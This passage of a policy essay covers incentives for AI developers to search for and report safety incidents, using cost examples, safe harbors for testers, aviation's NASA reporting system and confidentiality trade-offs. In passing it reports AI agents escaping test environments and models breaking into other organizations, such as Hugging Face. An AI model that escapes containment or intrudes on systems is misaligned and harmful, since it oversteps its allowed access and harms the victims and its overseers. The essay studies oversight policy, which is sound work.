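Relying on rivals to find and report problems would leave large gaps in AI. Rivals can test a released model, but not one that only employees use. They also need a clear standard that they can accuse each other of breaking, and the state laws don't provide one. A developer may also keep quiet about a competitor's problem if its own models have the same one, because reporting it might lead to rules for both. Official tests are therefore least likely to displace useful work by rivals when they cover things rivals can't access, such as internal models and logs.

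### How protection changes the decision to look

Laws and agreements can also reduce what a company loses by finding bad news. Suppose it would cost a developer $1 million to search its old test logs, and there is a 10 percent chance that the logs contain a serious intrusion. If the intrusion becomes known, the developer will pay a $30 million fine for poor containment, lose $20 million through bad publicity and spend $10 million on repairs. If the developer doesn't search, there is a 40 percent chance that someone else will find the intrusion.

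Not searching for intrusions costs a developer $2.4 million on average. The cost of searching depends on how the law treats developers that report intrusions they find.

| Protection for a developer that reports | Average cost of searching |
|---|---|
| None | $7 million |
| The report stays confidential | $5 million |
| No fine | $4 million |
| The report stays confidential and there is no fine | $2 million |

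Only the last option makes the developer search. If outside testers raised the chance of discovery from 40 percent to 70 percent, not searching would cost $4.2 million, and dropping the fine would be enough. Outside testing and protection therefore work better together. The protection must apply only to a developer that reports before the authorities find out, because otherwise it would also reduce the cost of not searching.

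A confidential report spares the developer any harm from publicity, unless the report leaks or a court orders the developer to hand it over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers worry that the same could happen to assessors' findings, and suggests agreeing in advance on how to handle legal demands.

Several companies can pool their incident reports by sending them to a neutral organization, which removes the names and publishes the patterns. This also lowers the cost of publicity, and each company learns from the others' mistakes. Arnold and Llerena propose pooling reports this way, but there are only a handful of developers, so readers might guess which company had an incident. If they guessed correctly half the time, the average cost of searching in the example would rise from $5 million to $6 million. Pooling might also tempt each company to wait for the others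 to search, as drug companies may have waited for each other's trials.

Fixed reporting dates take away a company's control over timing. When every company files quarterly, filing no longer signals that something has gone wrong, and a missing report stands out. A company could still write "nothing to report" every time without having looked, so the form would need to include what the company checked, such as how many logs it searched and by what method. Urgent incidents would need a separate deadline, since an intrusion found the day after a filing might otherwise go unreported for three months.

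Regulators can reduce fines for companies that report problems, as Arlen and Kraakman propose. The value of this offer depends on the size of the fine. US states have little to offer because their fines are small, while the European Union could waive hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators can also encourage companies to look for problems by giving a larger reduction for those found through a systematic search. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that meets the other conditions can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it found the violation this way, but only 75 percent of it otherwise.

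Regulators also have to promise the discount in advance. If the European Commission now reduced a penalty for Anthropic because the company had searched its own logs, Anthropic would benefit, but other developers would learn only that leniency was possible.

### Safe harbors for good-faith testing

A safe harbor can protect outside testers or the company itself. Outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued if their tests break a developer's terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith safety research in these ways. Such a promise makes testing less risky for outsiders, which raises the chance that a developer will hear about a danger it left unexamined. However, someone planning an attack could claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, a developer could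 require researchers to register or to promptly report what they find, although registration would alert the developer to a test meant to be unannounced.

Protection for companies is harder to design. A law might bar anyone from using a good-faith safety test as evidence in court. But as in the lawsuit example, a company whose own study can't be used against it might not pay to fix a danger it found. The company might also put its most damaging facts into a protected test report so that victims couldn't use them.

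Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors that don't create a gap in liability and that protect auditors only if they follow established best practices. A similarly conditional safe harbor for developers could protect the test report but not the facts in it, and could end if the company failed to fix a serious danger within a set time. A developer would then have a reason to test and to act on the result, but the conditions would also reduce the protection it could expect when deciding whether to test.

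### How US aviation collects confessions

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

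The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes the names, sends back a dated slip as proof of filing, and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database. It also alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

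The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it. If the agency learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the license if the person meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
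- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The second protection gives pilots a selfish reason to file, whereas confidentiality alone would only make filing harmless to them. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace doesn't know whether anyone noticed. Filing a report takes a few minutes and removes the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway.

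The words "should have" in the last condition also matter for strategic ignorance, because a pilot who avoids checking whether something went wrong can still run out of time to claim protection.

The program has limits that would matter for AI. Because reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to work out how often a problem happens. A rise in reports about one airport may mean more danger there or just that pilots are more willing to report. Pilots also usually notice their own mistakes without searching for them, while Anthropic found its intrusions only by going through its logs. A program that protected only the reporting of known incidents would give a developer no reason to search for unknown ones.

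A developer's employees are more like pilots, because an engineer who notices that a team canceled a test could report it in confidence to an outside organization. That would make it harder for the company to hide a decision not to test, though the engineer's colleagues might still guess who made the report.

### When reports become a shield or go nowhere

A separate program lets airlines avoid a fine by reporting their own violations to the FAA and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor knew that it kept flying them for several more days, on more than 1,400 flights. Later inspections found cracks in some of the planes.

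The program offered forgiveness in exchange for stopping the violation, but the airline and the supervisor treated disclosure as enough. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI developer could misuse a similar program by reporting a flaw in its monitoring every quarter and never repairing it. The regulator has to check that the company has fixed the problem, and someone independent of both has to be able to see whether the regulator checked.

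Reports can also reach an agency and have no effect. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that planes and helicopters had come within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years, including 85 times when they were much closer. The FAA had the data but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

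Reports therefore need to go to someone with the time and authority to act on them. For embedded assessments, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making one senior employee accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if that failed. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. A report could do the company more harm if it goes to the government, so a company may be less open with an assessor who can send it there.

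### What the public loses

Protecting those who report bad results can leave the public knowing less, even as officials learn more. Suppose AI developers have 100 serious incidents a year. Without a confidential way to report incidents, they find 20 and publish them all. With one, they find 60 and report them all to the government, but publish only five.

The argument for confidentiality is that most of those 60 reports wouldn't exist without it, so the public loses little by not seeing them. Officials can warn the other developers, and a fix protects people who never hear about the problem. The argument is strong if the officials are competent and willing to act. If they aren't, as with the helicopter route, secrecy also keeps journalists, researchers and voters from noticing.

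If reports stay confidential, customers can't tell which developers' agents keep escaping, so they can't avoid those developers. A careful company can't benefit from its good record, because outsiders can't tell it from one that has filed ten reports. People who have been harmed may not know whom to sue, or even that anything happened. Reports sent only to a government office wouldn't have warned the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into.

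Removing names from a report doesn't fully protect the developer. Researchers need to know what kind of model was involved, what tools it had and how it got out, and those details often identify the company. If the publisher removes them too, the company is safer but the report is less useful to other readers.

Governments should therefore reduce fines before they offer secrecy, because a smaller fine doesn't keep information from the public. It does weaken deterrence, so the discount shouldn't apply to deliberate violations or to compensation for victims. Where the fine is already small, a company mainly fears publicity, and a discount won't persuade it to look for problems. More outside testing might, since the company would then expect the problems to become public anyway.

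If that isn't enough, confidentiality could be offered for near misses, where the public loses least because it would rarely have heard about them anyway. Aviation's confidential reporting program similarly excludes accidents. If an AI agent left its test environment but was stopped before it reached anyone else, the incident could be reported confidentially. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would have to be disclosed to the victim, and normally to the public once the victim had had time to secure its systems.
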